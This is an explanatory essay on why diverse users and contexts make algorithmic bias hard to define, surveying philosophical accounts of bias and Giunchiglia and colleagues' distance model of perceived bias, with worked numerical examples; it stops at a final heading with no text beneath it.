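# Why diverse users and contexts make algorithmic bias hard to define, and what that means for transparency

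## The argument and the terms it uses

Algorithmic bias is unfair, inaccurate or lopsided behaviour in software that ranks, classifies, predicts or generates. The definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers results that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal between people or groups. Judging a result in any of these ways means comparing it with something, such as a record, a rule, another group's results or an idea of what people deserve. Some researchers argue that users will make that comparison differently because they differ in culture, language and upbringing, and that developers should therefore disclose the standards they built in.

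Giunchiglia, Otterbacher and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Algorithmic Transparency*, use the example of a snail to show why diverse users make algorithmic bias hard to define. Someone who grew up with European or Mediterranean cooking would probably list "food" among a snail's properties, while someone from East Asia might think of beauty products. Many people from the United States or Britain find snails repellent, and Jews and Muslims often share the aversion, since snails are neither kosher nor halal. If an image-labelling program tags a photograph of a snail as "food", the same label seems normal to the first person, a little strange to the second and possibly disgusting to the others.

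The snail is only an illustration (the evidence for the Anglo-American aversion is a nursery rhyme). It concerns what people find normal, and labelling a snail treats nobody unfairly. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to fairness. In many Western settings people read direct eye contact as a sign of confidence, while in some East Asian settings, including Japan, people find it disrespectful. A program that scored video job interviews and rewarded eye contact would mark down some applicants for behaviour they consider polite.

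The Cyprus Center for Algorithmic Transparency (CyCAT), a European Union project started in 2018 and based at the Open University of Cyprus, funded the paper by Giunchiglia and colleagues. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, CyCAT's stated aim was to promote transparency and digital skills as algorithms increasingly control what information people see. Its final report in CORDIS lists a finding from the project's literature survey that bears directly on the paper's argument, that users may not perceive a system as fair even when an audit finds it free of bias.

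The argument builds on the older idea of emergent bias. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from society, technical bias comes from the way a system is built, and emergent bias appears only in use, because the users, their knowledge or their values differ from those the design assumed. They called a system biased only if it discriminated systematically and unfairly. Giunchiglia and colleagues drop the requirement of unfairness and define the bias a person perceives as the distance between a system's output and what that person takes to be normal, whether or not the output is true. This definition makes bias easier to measure but doesn't settle whether a particular bias is objectionable.

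### The terms

An algorithmic system is software of the kind described above together with the setting in which people use it. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the CyCAT project, breaks such a system into parts. On an online marketplace for freelance work, for instance, a client enters a job (the input) and gets back a ranked list of workers (the output). The ranking comes from a model, a set of calculations learned from earlier records (the training data). Former clients, who are third parties, also affect the ranking through their ratings, and the operator may add a fairness rule. The client then interprets the list in light of their own knowledge and attitudes. Bias can enter at any of these points. One study cited in the survey found that women and people of colour ranked systematically lower on such marketplaces, partly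 because of the training data and partly because other users had rated them lower.

The imagined user is the person a developer has in mind, knowingly or not, while building the system. Deployment is the system's release to the people who will really use it. Context is the place, culture, language, institutions and purpose involved in that use. It can matter even when the code stays the same. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) point out that a model universities use to predict which students will succeed could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

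A standard is what someone compares a system's behaviour with when they call it biased. It may be a law, an official statistic, a rival system's output or a sense of what is normal. An audit tests a system's behaviour against a stated standard. When Matthew Kay and colleagues audited image search in 2015, they compared the share of women in the pictures returned for an occupation with the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. They noted that this choice was not neutral, since the statistics reflect the biases of working life. An auditor who wanted equal numbers of men and women in the pictures would have reached different findings about the same search engine.

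Transparency means making a system's data, workings, assumptions or effects known to the people who use it, judge it or are affected by it. It comes in degrees (Giunchiglia and colleagues distinguish five), starting with a user's suspicion that something is wrong. The argument here is for developer disclosure, meaning a developer's own account of the intended users, the data and what he or she treated as normal.

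### The argument in steps

Giunchiglia and colleagues do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. Developers build a system for imagined users.
2. The people who actually use it differ from those imagined users.
3. What people count as normal or fair varies with their context.
4. To call a system biased is to compare it with a standard of what is normal or fair.
5. So no single standard settles whether a system is biased.
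6. So people need to know which standard the developers built in.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims. Evidence about steps 1 and 2 comes from accounts of how particular systems were developed and what happened when other people started using them. It also comes from measurements of one system in several populations, which can show whether a mismatch between imagined and actual users changes the results. Surveys provide evidence about step 3.

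An analysis of 692 publications on AI bias by Shrestha and colleagues offers some evidence about who writes the field's standards. The United States accounted for 48.7% of first-authored papers overall and 58.3% in general fairness research, the area that supplies definitions and tests to the others. These numbers make it plausible, but do not prove, that the standards carry the assumptions of a few places. A count of authors by country does not show what they wrote, and a definition from one country may work well in another.

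Step 4 is a conceptual claim about what "bias" means, and the way to test it is to look for counterexamples. Most writers on the subject accept some version of it. Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, as systematic deviation from some norm or standard. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and justice, makes the same point with the question "biased relative to what standard?" Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Bias to Positionality* that people usually leave the "relative to" unstated.

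Some differences that a standard reveals are not biases in the moral sense. *McBE* (2025), which presents a set of Chinese-language tests for bias in language models, distinguishes bias from cultural difference. Completing "The ___ man went to the mosque" with "Muslim" reflects a real probability and demeans nobody. Saying that women should care only about their children, however, assigns them a restrictive role. Either output could surprise some observer, so a measure of surprise alone would not distinguish them.

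Step 5 is the weakest step in the argument because it can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that no standard exists that all of a system's users would accept. This follows fairly directly from steps 3 and 4, provided the variation in step 3 applies to the users and outputs in question. The ambitious reading is that none of the competing standards is the right one. This does not follow, because people can disagree about a matter that has an answer. *Justice After Identity* notes that a model may appear politically biased because it rejects a factual falsehood. Users who believe the falsehood do perceive a deviation from what they think is normal, but they wrongly attribute the error to the model.

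Giunchiglia and colleagues seem to take a middle position. They write that there is "no single standard" for judging a system's behaviour, and they do not think anyone can construct a final, objective reference point. But they also say that people who share a language, a culture or similar experiences can typically agree on whether a system is biased. If so, a local standard may be enough for a system with local users, and judging bias becomes harder as the users become more diverse.

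Step 6 is a moral claim about what developers owe to other people. It also makes a factual assumption that people who learn of a built-in standard can do something useful with the knowledge. Only experiments with users, or experience with actual disclosures, could confirm this. Giunchiglia and colleagues go further and call transparency "the definitive solution for bias elimination", which is hard to reconcile with their own definition. If bias is the distance between an output and what an observer expects, publishing the developer's expectations does not change the output and usually does not change what the observer expects. A user who reads that an image labeller treats snails as food still gets the label "food", but the disclosure can explain the label and help the user decide whether to rely on it.

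Disclosure is only one possible response to steps 1 to 5. Developers could also adapt the system to each context, let users choose among standards, or keep it out of places they did not design it for. Giunchiglia and colleagues demand more disclosure when the stakes are higher. An adult using a search engine may need only a general awareness of its biases, but they insist on developer disclosure when software processes photographs of suspects in a criminal case.

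Murray-Rust and colleagues make the most recent version of the argument. They say decisions about loans or jobs can often be judged against an outside standard, such as a discrimination law. But a language model in general use makes no single decision that anyone could audit, so they would ask what position its output reflects rather than how far it deviates from neutrality. They mention policies that require people to use their "real" names. Asking whether such a policy is biased assumes that someone knows what a real name is, and there is no universal standard for that. They still call for disclosure, but they have given up hope of an unbiased system.

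### Three meanings of "hard to define"

When people say that bias is hard to define, they may mean that the word is ambiguous, that people disagree, or that there is no fact about what is biased independent of viewpoint. These are separate problems, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of the term. The word "bias" once meant just a slant, as in cloth cut on the diagonal. It came into English through the game of bowls, where it described the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. Statisticians later used it for the gap between an estimate and the true value, and only some of its uses imply blame. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017)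 complain that writers confuse the debate about when to act by switching between the descriptive and pejorative uses.

Suppose that racism at a university has held some students back. A student-success model that faithfully reproduces the past record has no statistical bias, because it matches the data, but it may be morally biased for the same reason. Calling the model "unbiased" without saying in which sense tells the university very little. Authors can resolve this ambiguity by stating which sense they mean, though philosophers disagree about how many senses there are. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a separate, non-pejorative sense of the word.

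Fazelpour and Danks point out that even if members of a university all define "bias" in the same way, they may still disagree about how much weight to give to overall retention, to the success of students who were unlikely to succeed, or to making up for past injustice. In politics, people with different values can sometimes agree on the same policy. But an algorithm's goal must be exact, so even small differences in values usually lead to different algorithms.

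Such disputes can also arise among people who share a culture. The best-known one arose in the United States over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, defenders of COMPAS considered it fair because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica considered it unfair because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were significantly more likely to have received a high-risk score. Both sides had the facts right, so more data would not have settled the dispute. The share of people who reoffended, called the base rate, differed between the two groups. Computer scientists then proved that when base rates differ, no program can satisfy both standards unless it predicts perfectly.

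The last and most radical meaning is moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person's outlook. If it is correct, "this system is unfairly biased" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the culture or outlook. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* starts its case from the observation that people live, and have lived, by incompatible moral norms. This descriptive disagreement, the fact that people hold different moral views, does not by itself settle whether any of those views is right.

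Someone can accept that bias is relative to a standard without being a relativist. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or a standard of correctness. A coin that is biased relative to the standard of a fair coin is biased whoever tosses it. A referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality even if every spectator supports that team. On Kelly's account, the ambitious reading of step 5 fails wherever a genuine norm applies. A relativist would reply that norms are genuine only for those who live by them. Surveys cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept that people disagree about what counts as biased.

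## What makes something biased, according to philosophers

Most philosophers who write about bias agree that it is a departure from a standard, but they disagree about which departures count. Some count departures from any standard. Others count only departures that are unfair, or only departures from norms that people really ought to follow. The choice affects step 5 of the argument, which claims that no single standard settles whether a system is biased. This claim is almost trivially true if any standard will do, but it is a bold one if the standard must be a norm that people really ought to follow.

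### Deviation from any standard

Danks and London use "bias" to mean any deviation from a standard, whether statistical, moral, legal or social. They call this an older and more neutral sense of the word.

Danks and London's main example comes from the job market. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the general population, so both professions have a statistical bias, but these numbers alone don't show a moral one. Danks and London think the shortage of women in aerospace is the better reason to suspect unfairness, because women have historically faced discrimination at work and men have not. Still, something unfair may be keeping men out of speech pathology. Finding out would require facts about why people enter and leave the profession, and a moral standard for judging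 those facts.

Developers sometimes add one bias to prevent another. Danks and London imagine a program that helps allocate healthcare in a population where the status quo is unjust. Its developers might deliberately train it on data showing the distribution they would like to see instead of the one that exists. This would give the program a statistical bias in order to avoid a moral one. Danks and London also mention an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing at enemy fighters near a UNESCO-protected site. Its decisions deviate from those of a "neutral" program, but few people would want to remove the deviation. They therefore consider it uninformative to call an algorithm biased without saying which standard it deviates from, by how much, and whether the deviation is objectionable all things considered.

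In some cases no program can satisfy every standard. A person's gender, for instance, may help predict something an employer wants to know, even though a moral or legal norm forbids using it. A program must then either use gender and break the norm, or ignore gender and make predictions that deviate from the statistics. Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" has a clear meaning in such cases.

People can also disagree about the moral standard itself. Some people think a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash should minimise deaths, whoever the victims are. Others think it may give its passengers' lives extra weight. Whatever the manufacturer chooses, someone will consider the car biased. Danks and London add that even a person who objects to favouring passengers might tolerate it if it were the only way to get people to trust a technology that would reduce road deaths overall.

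### Five sources of bias and the Pittsburgh car

Danks and London list five ways in which a bias can arise:

- Training data: the records a program learns from do not match the population, or the moral ideal, that matters for its task.
- Focus: the program uses information it ought not to use, such as a legally protected trait, or leaves out information that would improve its predictions.
- Processing: the method of calculation tilts the results, often on purpose. Statisticians sometimes prefer a slightly biased estimate because it is more stable when they have little data.
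- Transfer context: someone uses the program outside the setting its developers intended.
- Interpretation: a user, or another program, misreads the output. A "surveillance value" attached to a person could mean that the system is unsure who they are, that they are probably doing something suspicious, or that they resemble people in a database of past wrongdoers.

Transfer context is the source of bias closest to steps 1 and 2 of the argument, where a system built for imagined users is used by different ones. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh, where it learns local driving customs. The car may be unbiased by the standard of Pittsburgh traffic. But if the company means to sell it throughout the United States, the car is biased because its training data cover too little of the intended territory.

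Suppose the company trains the car properly for the whole country, but someone ships it to the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. The car will drive dangerously. Danks and London would call this transfer context bias rather than blame the training data, because the company never intended the car for British roads. They would blame the training data for the same failure if the company had intended to sell the car worldwide.

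What the fault is called therefore depends on the setting the developer intended, although the danger to a British pedestrian is the same either way. Danks and London note that developers often leave this setting unstated. Without a statement of intended use, nobody can tell whether the developer trained the system badly or someone else used it in the wrong place. This is a reason for developers to disclose the intended use even when values don't clash. But because blame depends on the intended use, developers also have a motive to describe it narrowly and shift the blame to whoever deploys the system.

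British and American drivers presumably agree that people should keep to the side of the road that the law prescribes, but their laws differ. Danks and London describe a subtler case, in which a research hospital's program is used at a rural clinic. The patients there are different, so the predictions will probably be less accurate. If the program also assumes that the clinic has the hospital's resources, it may allocate care in ways that are morally wrong. This could happen even if the doctors in both places had identical values. Some bias therefore follows from differences in circumstances alone, so step 3, the claim that ideas of what is normal or fair vary, is not needed to establish it.

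A change of purpose can have the same effect as a change of place. Fazelpour and Danks suppose that a university measures student success by first-year grades, and that minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. If the university uses the predictions to decide on admission or financial aid, it may disadvantage those students more than if it had used second-year grades. If it uses the same code to decide who gets extra support, those students may benefit.

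### Only unfair discrimination

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so deviation alone does not count as bias. A system discriminates unfairly, in their definition, if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate the definition with a program that advises a lender. If it turns down applicants who consistently fail to pay their bills, it discriminates between applicants, but on grounds that matter to a lender. If it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, it discriminates unfairly. If a random glitch corrupts the record of an applicant who happens to have such a surname, the result is unfair to that applicant. But the glitch could have hit anybody, so they would call the program unreliable,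 not biased.

An error can be systematic without being unfair in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. During the 1991 Gulf War, a software fault made the American Patriot missile system less accurate at tracking incoming missiles the longer it ran without a restart, and people died as a result. Friedman and Nissenbaum still do not call the fault a bias, because it did not unfairly favour some people over others. Danks and London could call it a statistical bias while agreeing on all the facts. For Friedman and Nissenbaum, calling a system biased is already a moral criticism that needs moral support, whereas for Danks and London that criticism has to be made separately.

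The moral definition can be hard to apply across a diverse group because people may disagree about what is "unreasonable or inappropriate". People who agree that a lender should be allowed to consider an applicant's payment record may disagree about whether it should be allowed to consider a postcode or the debts of close relatives. The definition clarifies what they disagree about but does not settle it.

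### Whether an algorithm itself can be biased

Fazelpour and Danks argue that developers almost always optimise an algorithm for some measure of success, and that choosing the measure means ranking some outcomes above others. This is their reply to the neutrality thesis, which holds that a tool such as a hammer has no values and that only its use is open to moral judgment. The thesis may seem to apply to code, making it wrong to call the code itself biased, because the same code can be biased in one use and not in another.

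Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. The paper starts from a 2020 Twitter dispute about a program for sharpening blurred photographs, which had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Stinson thinks such disputes are partly about what "algorithm" means. Calling an algorithm biased sounds silly if the word means pure mathematics, but makes obvious sense if it means a whole system used by a police force or an employer. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task.

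Alphabetical order is a rule of this kind. It does no harm at a conference registration desk. But in the 2020/21 school year, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign children to online classes and then could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. Stinson regards this as unfair discrimination by Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, since the children lost schooling on the basis of a stand-in for race.

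The names were correct, so the only way to "fix the data" would have been to give the children new surnames. Stinson compares this with an exam for a large university mathematics course. In the room for the end of the alphabet, all but one of about 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. The room had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged. Alphabetical order sorted people by ethnicity in both cases, but it did harm only where something was scarce.

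Some algorithms disadvantage small groups even when the data are complete and correct. Stinson's example is k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters while keeping each point as close as possible to the centre of its cluster. Suppose the data consist of a large, spread-out group and a small group some distance away, and k-means has to find two clusters. It can minimise the total distance by placing both centres inside the large group, which leaves the small group as outliers. Other researchers found that a simple change to the quantity being minimised gives each group its own centre. Maximising average accuracy, a very common goal in machine learning, also tends to favour whatever works for the majority. A developer who pictures a typical user and optimises for the average may therefore disadvantage other people even when the data contain no errors.

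Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is to blame for it. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of COVID-19 and used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had given. If a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, the model could not award one, however good the pupil's own record. Stinson locates the fault in the model, since the schools' past results were complete. Locating it there does not establish whether the people who built the model were malicious, negligent or unlucky, and a programmer's good intentions do not show that a model is fair.

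In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that algorithms are the right thing to examine. Narayanan writes that their statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so critics should look at the organisations and politics around the algorithms. The Toronto example supports this view to some extent. The school boards could have kept alphabetical order and hired teachers sooner, or assigned the available teachers to classes at random. The k-means example is better evidence for Stinson's view, because changing the algorithm itself removes the problem. In both examples, though, someone has to know what the algorithm is for to tell whether anything is wrong.

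### Kelly's genuine norms

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly looks for what biased people, coins, polls and institutions have in common, and describes bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. A review in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a criminal court, which aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Occasional failures caused by poor evidence do not make the court biased, but a pattern of failures does, for example when the judge presumes that defendants of a certain race are guilty.

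For Kelly, a norm is not genuine merely because people usually follow it or because it describes what is statistically common. Giunchiglia and colleagues, by contrast, measure bias from what an observer expects. Someone startled to see a snail labelled as food has noticed a departure from a custom, but on Kelly's account they would need to name a genuine norm that the label breaks before calling it biased in the pejorative sense.

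Kelly does accept that bias is relative in one respect. As Public Discourse retells his example, Frieda is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge but not if she is a witness who saw the crime, because different norms apply to the two roles even when her state of mind is the same. Whether she is biased depends on her role, not on who is watching her.

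Who seems biased, however, depends on the observer. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023), Kelly examines when people are committed to thinking that those who disagree with them are biased, simply because of how they disagree. Suppose two raters, Ann and Ben, label the same hundred social media posts as offensive or harmless. They agree on eighty. The other twenty all contain slang from one neighbourhood, and Ann calls them harmless while Ben calls them offensive. Ann can conclude that Ben's mistakes all run in one direction without knowing his motives. As long as each trusts their own labels, Ann has to think Ben is biased against the slang, and Ben has to think Ann is biased in its favour. If the twenty posts had nothing in common, each might just think the other careless.

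This does not mean that Ann and Ben are both right. Kelly gives the analogy of a religious student who believes his religion's doctrines but will not say that people with incompatible beliefs are mistaken. This position is unstable, because believing a doctrine commits him to thinking that those who deny it are wrong. Members of two incompatible religions must each think the other mistaken, but that does not make both religions true. Similarly, Kelly can explain why accusations of bias so often provoke counter-accusations without concluding that bias is subjective.

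Kelly's account also helps to sort disputes about bias. People may disagree about whether the departures form a pattern, whether the norm is genuine, or whether anyone has violated it. The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores was about which of two norms mattered. On Kelly's account, they could both be genuine, in which case the program was bound to depart from one of them, whoever was judging it. Kelly also argues that morality and rationality sometimes require a person to be biased. In one of his examples, as Public Discourse tells it, a basketball referee is right to make biased calls because terrorists will murder his family unless he fixes the match.

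Psychologists have found that people tend to consider themselves less biased than their peers. People judge their own views by the norms they already hold, so they usually find nothing wrong. Kelly thinks this is more than a quirk of human psychology, and that not even God could have made people who reliably detect their own biases by introspection. If he is right, developers who sincerely look for bias in their own assumptions will learn little from finding none. Outside auditors can help, but they will find their own norms just as hard to question.

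### Systematic mistakes that are not biases

Some systematic departures from a standard do not seem to be biases. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly himself considers people who systematically mispronounce words or make the same mistake in long division. A reviewer of his book adds a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and wrongly penalises the attacker whenever a defender steps sideways into the attacker's path. The referee makes this mistake equally often for both teams. He departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased.

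Kelly replies that he is offering what philosophers call an explication, a tidied-up concept that captures what is important in an everyday one and may differ from it at the margins. He is not trying to list conditions that fit every use of the word. The reviewer answers that the difference is not marginal, because on Kelly's account someone who keeps making the same logical error would count as a biased reasoner, and hardly anybody talks that way.

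Kelly's other defence is to distinguish a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one, which would cover things like weighted coins. The repeated mistakes could then be biases in the non-pejorative sense. Berker argues that this distinction does not answer the counterexamples. The reviewer's point about logic suggests a possible reason, since people do criticise invalid reasoning and so the non-pejorative sense does not seem to fit. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), a reply to his critics, Kelly resists Berker's suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. If Berker were right, Danks and London's neutral definition would be a misuse too, as would much of the technical vocabulary of statistics. Tidier usage does not seem worth that loss, which researchers can avoid by saying "statistical bias" when they mean it.

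Another part of Kelly's theory may offer a better answer to the referee example. He thinks that typical biases breach symmetry, the principle of treating like cases alike. The confused referee treats both teams alike, which explains why he does not seem biased. By the same reasoning, a dictation program may be biased if it garbles one accent more than the others, but if it garbles every accent equally, it is just a bad product.

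Adding symmetry makes Kelly's account similar to Friedman and Nissenbaum's, which also required that some people lose out relative to others. It also brings back the problem of diverse opinions, because no two cases are alike in every respect. A lender who offers worse terms to tenants than to homeowners is treating different cases differently, but the tenants and the lender would disagree about whether that difference should matter.

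### Bias as a way of filling gaps in the evidence

Johnson defines bias by what it does, an approach the philosopher Louise Antony has also defended. Evidence almost always fits several conclusions, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. On this view, a bias is whatever systematically steers a person or machine towards some of those conclusions over others that fit the evidence equally well.

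For example, a shaded circle on a page could be a bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below or a flat drawing. People usually see a bump or a hollow, depending on the shading, because their visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption works well under the sun, but creatures in the deep sea, where light might come from below, would do better with the opposite one. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning program also needs assumptions, or an "inductive bias", to generalise from the examples it has seen to new ones. In this sense, an unbiased learning program would be useless, even if someone could build one.

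Johnson applies the same idea to social bias with the example of Mary, who applies to graduate school in mathematics. Mr. T rejects her because he believes, and has written in books, that women are worse at abstract thought. Ms. O sincerely believes in equality, but Mary seems less suitable to her for reasons she cannot explain. A program called MatGPT rejects Mary because it learned from past students, and most of the successful ones were men. All three move from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, so Johnson says they share a bias even though they reach the conclusion in different ways. Each case may need a different remedy, since an argument might conceivably change Mr. T's mind but would have no effect on MatGPT.

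A fourth evaluator, Dr. R, looks only at test scores and avoids any information about gender. Suppose women score lower because they have less access to help preparing for the test. Johnson thinks one could then argue that Dr. R's method is biased against women. To detect such a bias, an auditor would have to study the social conditions that affected the scores as well as the rule Dr. R applied to them.

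Johnson's definition is neutral, so it covers both the useful assumption about light and the harmful one about Mary. Identifying which biases are bad requires a further theory, and Johnson thinks an account like Kelly's could provide one. Kelly is less willing to combine the two, and his *In Defense of Bias* argues that many typical biases are not best understood as responses to underdetermination. A referee who clearly sees a foul and ignores it because he likes the team seems to be an example, since he is biased even though the evidence left nothing open. Johnson's account looks strongest for systems that learn from data, since they always have to go beyond the examples they were trained on, and weakest for people who know the right answer and act against it.

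### What diversity changes

For Danks and London, different users and settings call for different standards. The car needs a new standard when it crosses a border, and the student-success model needs one when the university uses it for a new purpose. People can often agree on the right standard once they know where and why someone is using the system. Friedman and Nissenbaum also ask which grounds for treating people differently are reasonable, and users may well disagree about that.

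On Johnson's account, an assumption that works well in the setting where a system learned it can become unreliable and harmful in a new one, just as the visual system's assumption about light would fail in the deep sea. This can happen without anyone noticing, even if all the users share the same values.

Kelly's account is most useful for explaining who can see a bias. In a book excerpt published by Princeton Alumni Weekly, he notes that Thomas Jefferson praised George Washington as a man whose decisions no interest, friendship or hatred could bias. Washington did have biases, Kelly writes, but Jefferson couldn't see some of them because he and the people he regarded as his peers shared them. A team of developers with similar backgrounds is in the same position. Users from other backgrounds may notice biases that the team cannot, which is a good reason to ask them, but their complaints are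 not proof because they have blind spots too.

In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly goes further and argues that someone's social surroundings can be enough to make them biased, even when there is nothing wrong with how they think. Similarly, a program that learns without error from an unjust society's records may be biased even though checking each step of its calculations would reveal nothing wrong.

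Diversity might also raise doubts about whether any standard is correct. Kelly's definition cannot refute moral relativism, because it presupposes genuine norms without saying which norms are genuine. But people with different customs may still share a norm that settles whether something is biased. An American and a Japanese job applicant may have opposite ideas of good manners and still agree that an employer should choose people for their ability to do the job. By that norm, the program that scores job interviews and rewards eye contact is biased if it marks down capable applicants for looking away. The self-driving car is a harder case, because people who disagree about whether it may favour its passengers may share no further norm that would settle the matter.

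## A formal model of bias as distance from what an observer expects

Giunchiglia and colleagues define perceived bias as a distance, which offers a way to measure how far a system departs from a standard. They treat the system's output and a person's idea of what is normal as two points in a space of properties. The geometry is simple, but choosing the space, the reference point and the way to measure distance is harder, and each choice can change who finds the system biased and how biased they find it.

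### The symbols

The space S consists of the properties someone uses to describe a thing, with one dimension for each property. For a snail the dimensions might be "food", "pet" and "beauty product", and a description has a position along each of them. Different properties occur to different people, so S can vary from person to person. In a pilot study by Giunchiglia, Kleanthous and colleagues (2021), reported in *Transparency Paths*, computer science researchers collected pictures of "washing hands" and "home", listed the properties that mattered in them, and compared lists. Of the six who answered a questionnaire, five said they had overlooked something about washing hands, and all six said so about homes. Six people are too few to prove much, but they were attending a workshop on fairness and were probably more alert to such gaps than most developers.

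The reference point O is the position in S that a person takes to be normal. M is the metric, the rule for measuring how far apart two points are. A person i has a context C_i = (S_i, O_i), which here means only that person's way of describing the world and idea of what is normal, and not the wider circumstances in which people use a system. A statement a is any description of the world, such as a label or a page of search results. The bias that person i perceives in it is

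PB_i(a) = ||a − O_i||

where the double bars stand for distance under the metric M. The result is zero if the statement matches what the person takes to be normal, and it is never negative.

Algorithmic bias involves two people, the developer D and an observer V, who may or may not be a user. Giunchiglia and colleagues take the developer's context to be the system's default, because software has no outlook of its own. Somebody decides which records to train it on, which properties to represent and what counts as a correct answer, and those decisions build that person's assumptions into the system. In one of their examples, a developer writes the rules by which a dating service recommends partners, following her own sense of a good match. A researcher who audits the recommendations then judges them by his. (They use "developer" loosely for anyone involved in making the system, so in practice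 the default may mix the assumptions of many people.)

The observer's perceived bias is ||a − O_V||. Since one odd output may be a fluke, an auditor usually wants the average over a representative sample of N outputs:

average perceived bias = (1/N) × (||a_1 − O_V|| + ||a_2 − O_V|| + … + ||a_N − O_V||)

### Three observers of one results page

Suppose an image search for some occupation returns pictures in which 35% of the people are women. Here S has one dimension, the share of women, and the distance is the difference in percentage points. Carla has read the national labour statistics and expects 40%. Deniz grew up in a place where few women do this job, and he expects 15%. Emeka thinks pictures of a job should show men and women equally often, so his reference point is 50%.

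| Observer | Reference point | Distance from 35% | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 40% | 5 points | Too few women |
| Deniz | 15% | 20 points | Too many women |
| Emeka | 50% | 15 points | Too few women |

All three perceive bias. Deniz perceives the most, but in the opposite direction from the other two. If the operator raised the share of women to 40%, Carla's distance would fall to zero and Emeka's to 10 points, while Deniz's would rise to 25 points.

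No results page can satisfy all three observers, and the best compromise depends on how the operator combines their distances. If the operator adds the distances, the best page shows 40% women, for a total of 35 points instead of the present 40. If the operator squares each distance first, so that large gaps weigh more, the present 35% is already the best. An operator who wants to minimize the largest distance would choose 32.5%, which is 17.5 points from what Deniz and Emeka each expect. Giunchiglia and colleagues average over outputs, not people, so their model gives no basis for choosing between these options.

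Emeka's case also shows that O is ambiguous. He may well predict that the search will show mostly men, because it always does. If O meant what he predicts, he would perceive no bias in a page that he considers unfair. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe O as what a person perceives as "expected, normal, or unbiased", but a person can expect a result, or see it as normal, and still consider it biased. The model makes more sense if O is the standard a person would accept, whether or not the person expects a system to meet it.

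### How the metric changes the answer

When the model includes more than one property, there are several reasonable ways to measure distance. Suppose an auditor scores the results page on the share of women and the share of people over fifty, and sets the actual output at (0,0). Fatima thinks both shares should be 3 points higher, so her reference point is (3,3). Goran is content with the share of women but thinks the share of people over fifty should be 5 points higher, so his is (0,5).

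By straight-line (Euclidean) distance, Fatima is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 from the output and Goran is 5 away, so Goran perceives more bias. By summed (Manhattan) distance, Fatima is 3 + 3 = 6 away and Goran is still 5 away, so Fatima perceives more. Neither metric is wrong. Straight-line distance gives extra weight to one large gap, while summed distance depends only on the total size of the gaps.

Giunchiglia and colleagues also mention cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two points as seen from the origin. The distance is therefore zero between a description that links snails weakly to both food and pets and one that links them strongly to both in the same proportions. Distance can also depend on units, since an auditor who records average age in months instead of years makes every age gap twelve times larger relative to gaps in other properties.

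The numbers are harder to compare if two observers describe the page by different properties, because someone would first have to translate one observer's space into the other's. Giunchiglia and colleagues leave that translation to future work, noting that some properties have no natural order along which to measure distance.

### How auditors choose the reference point

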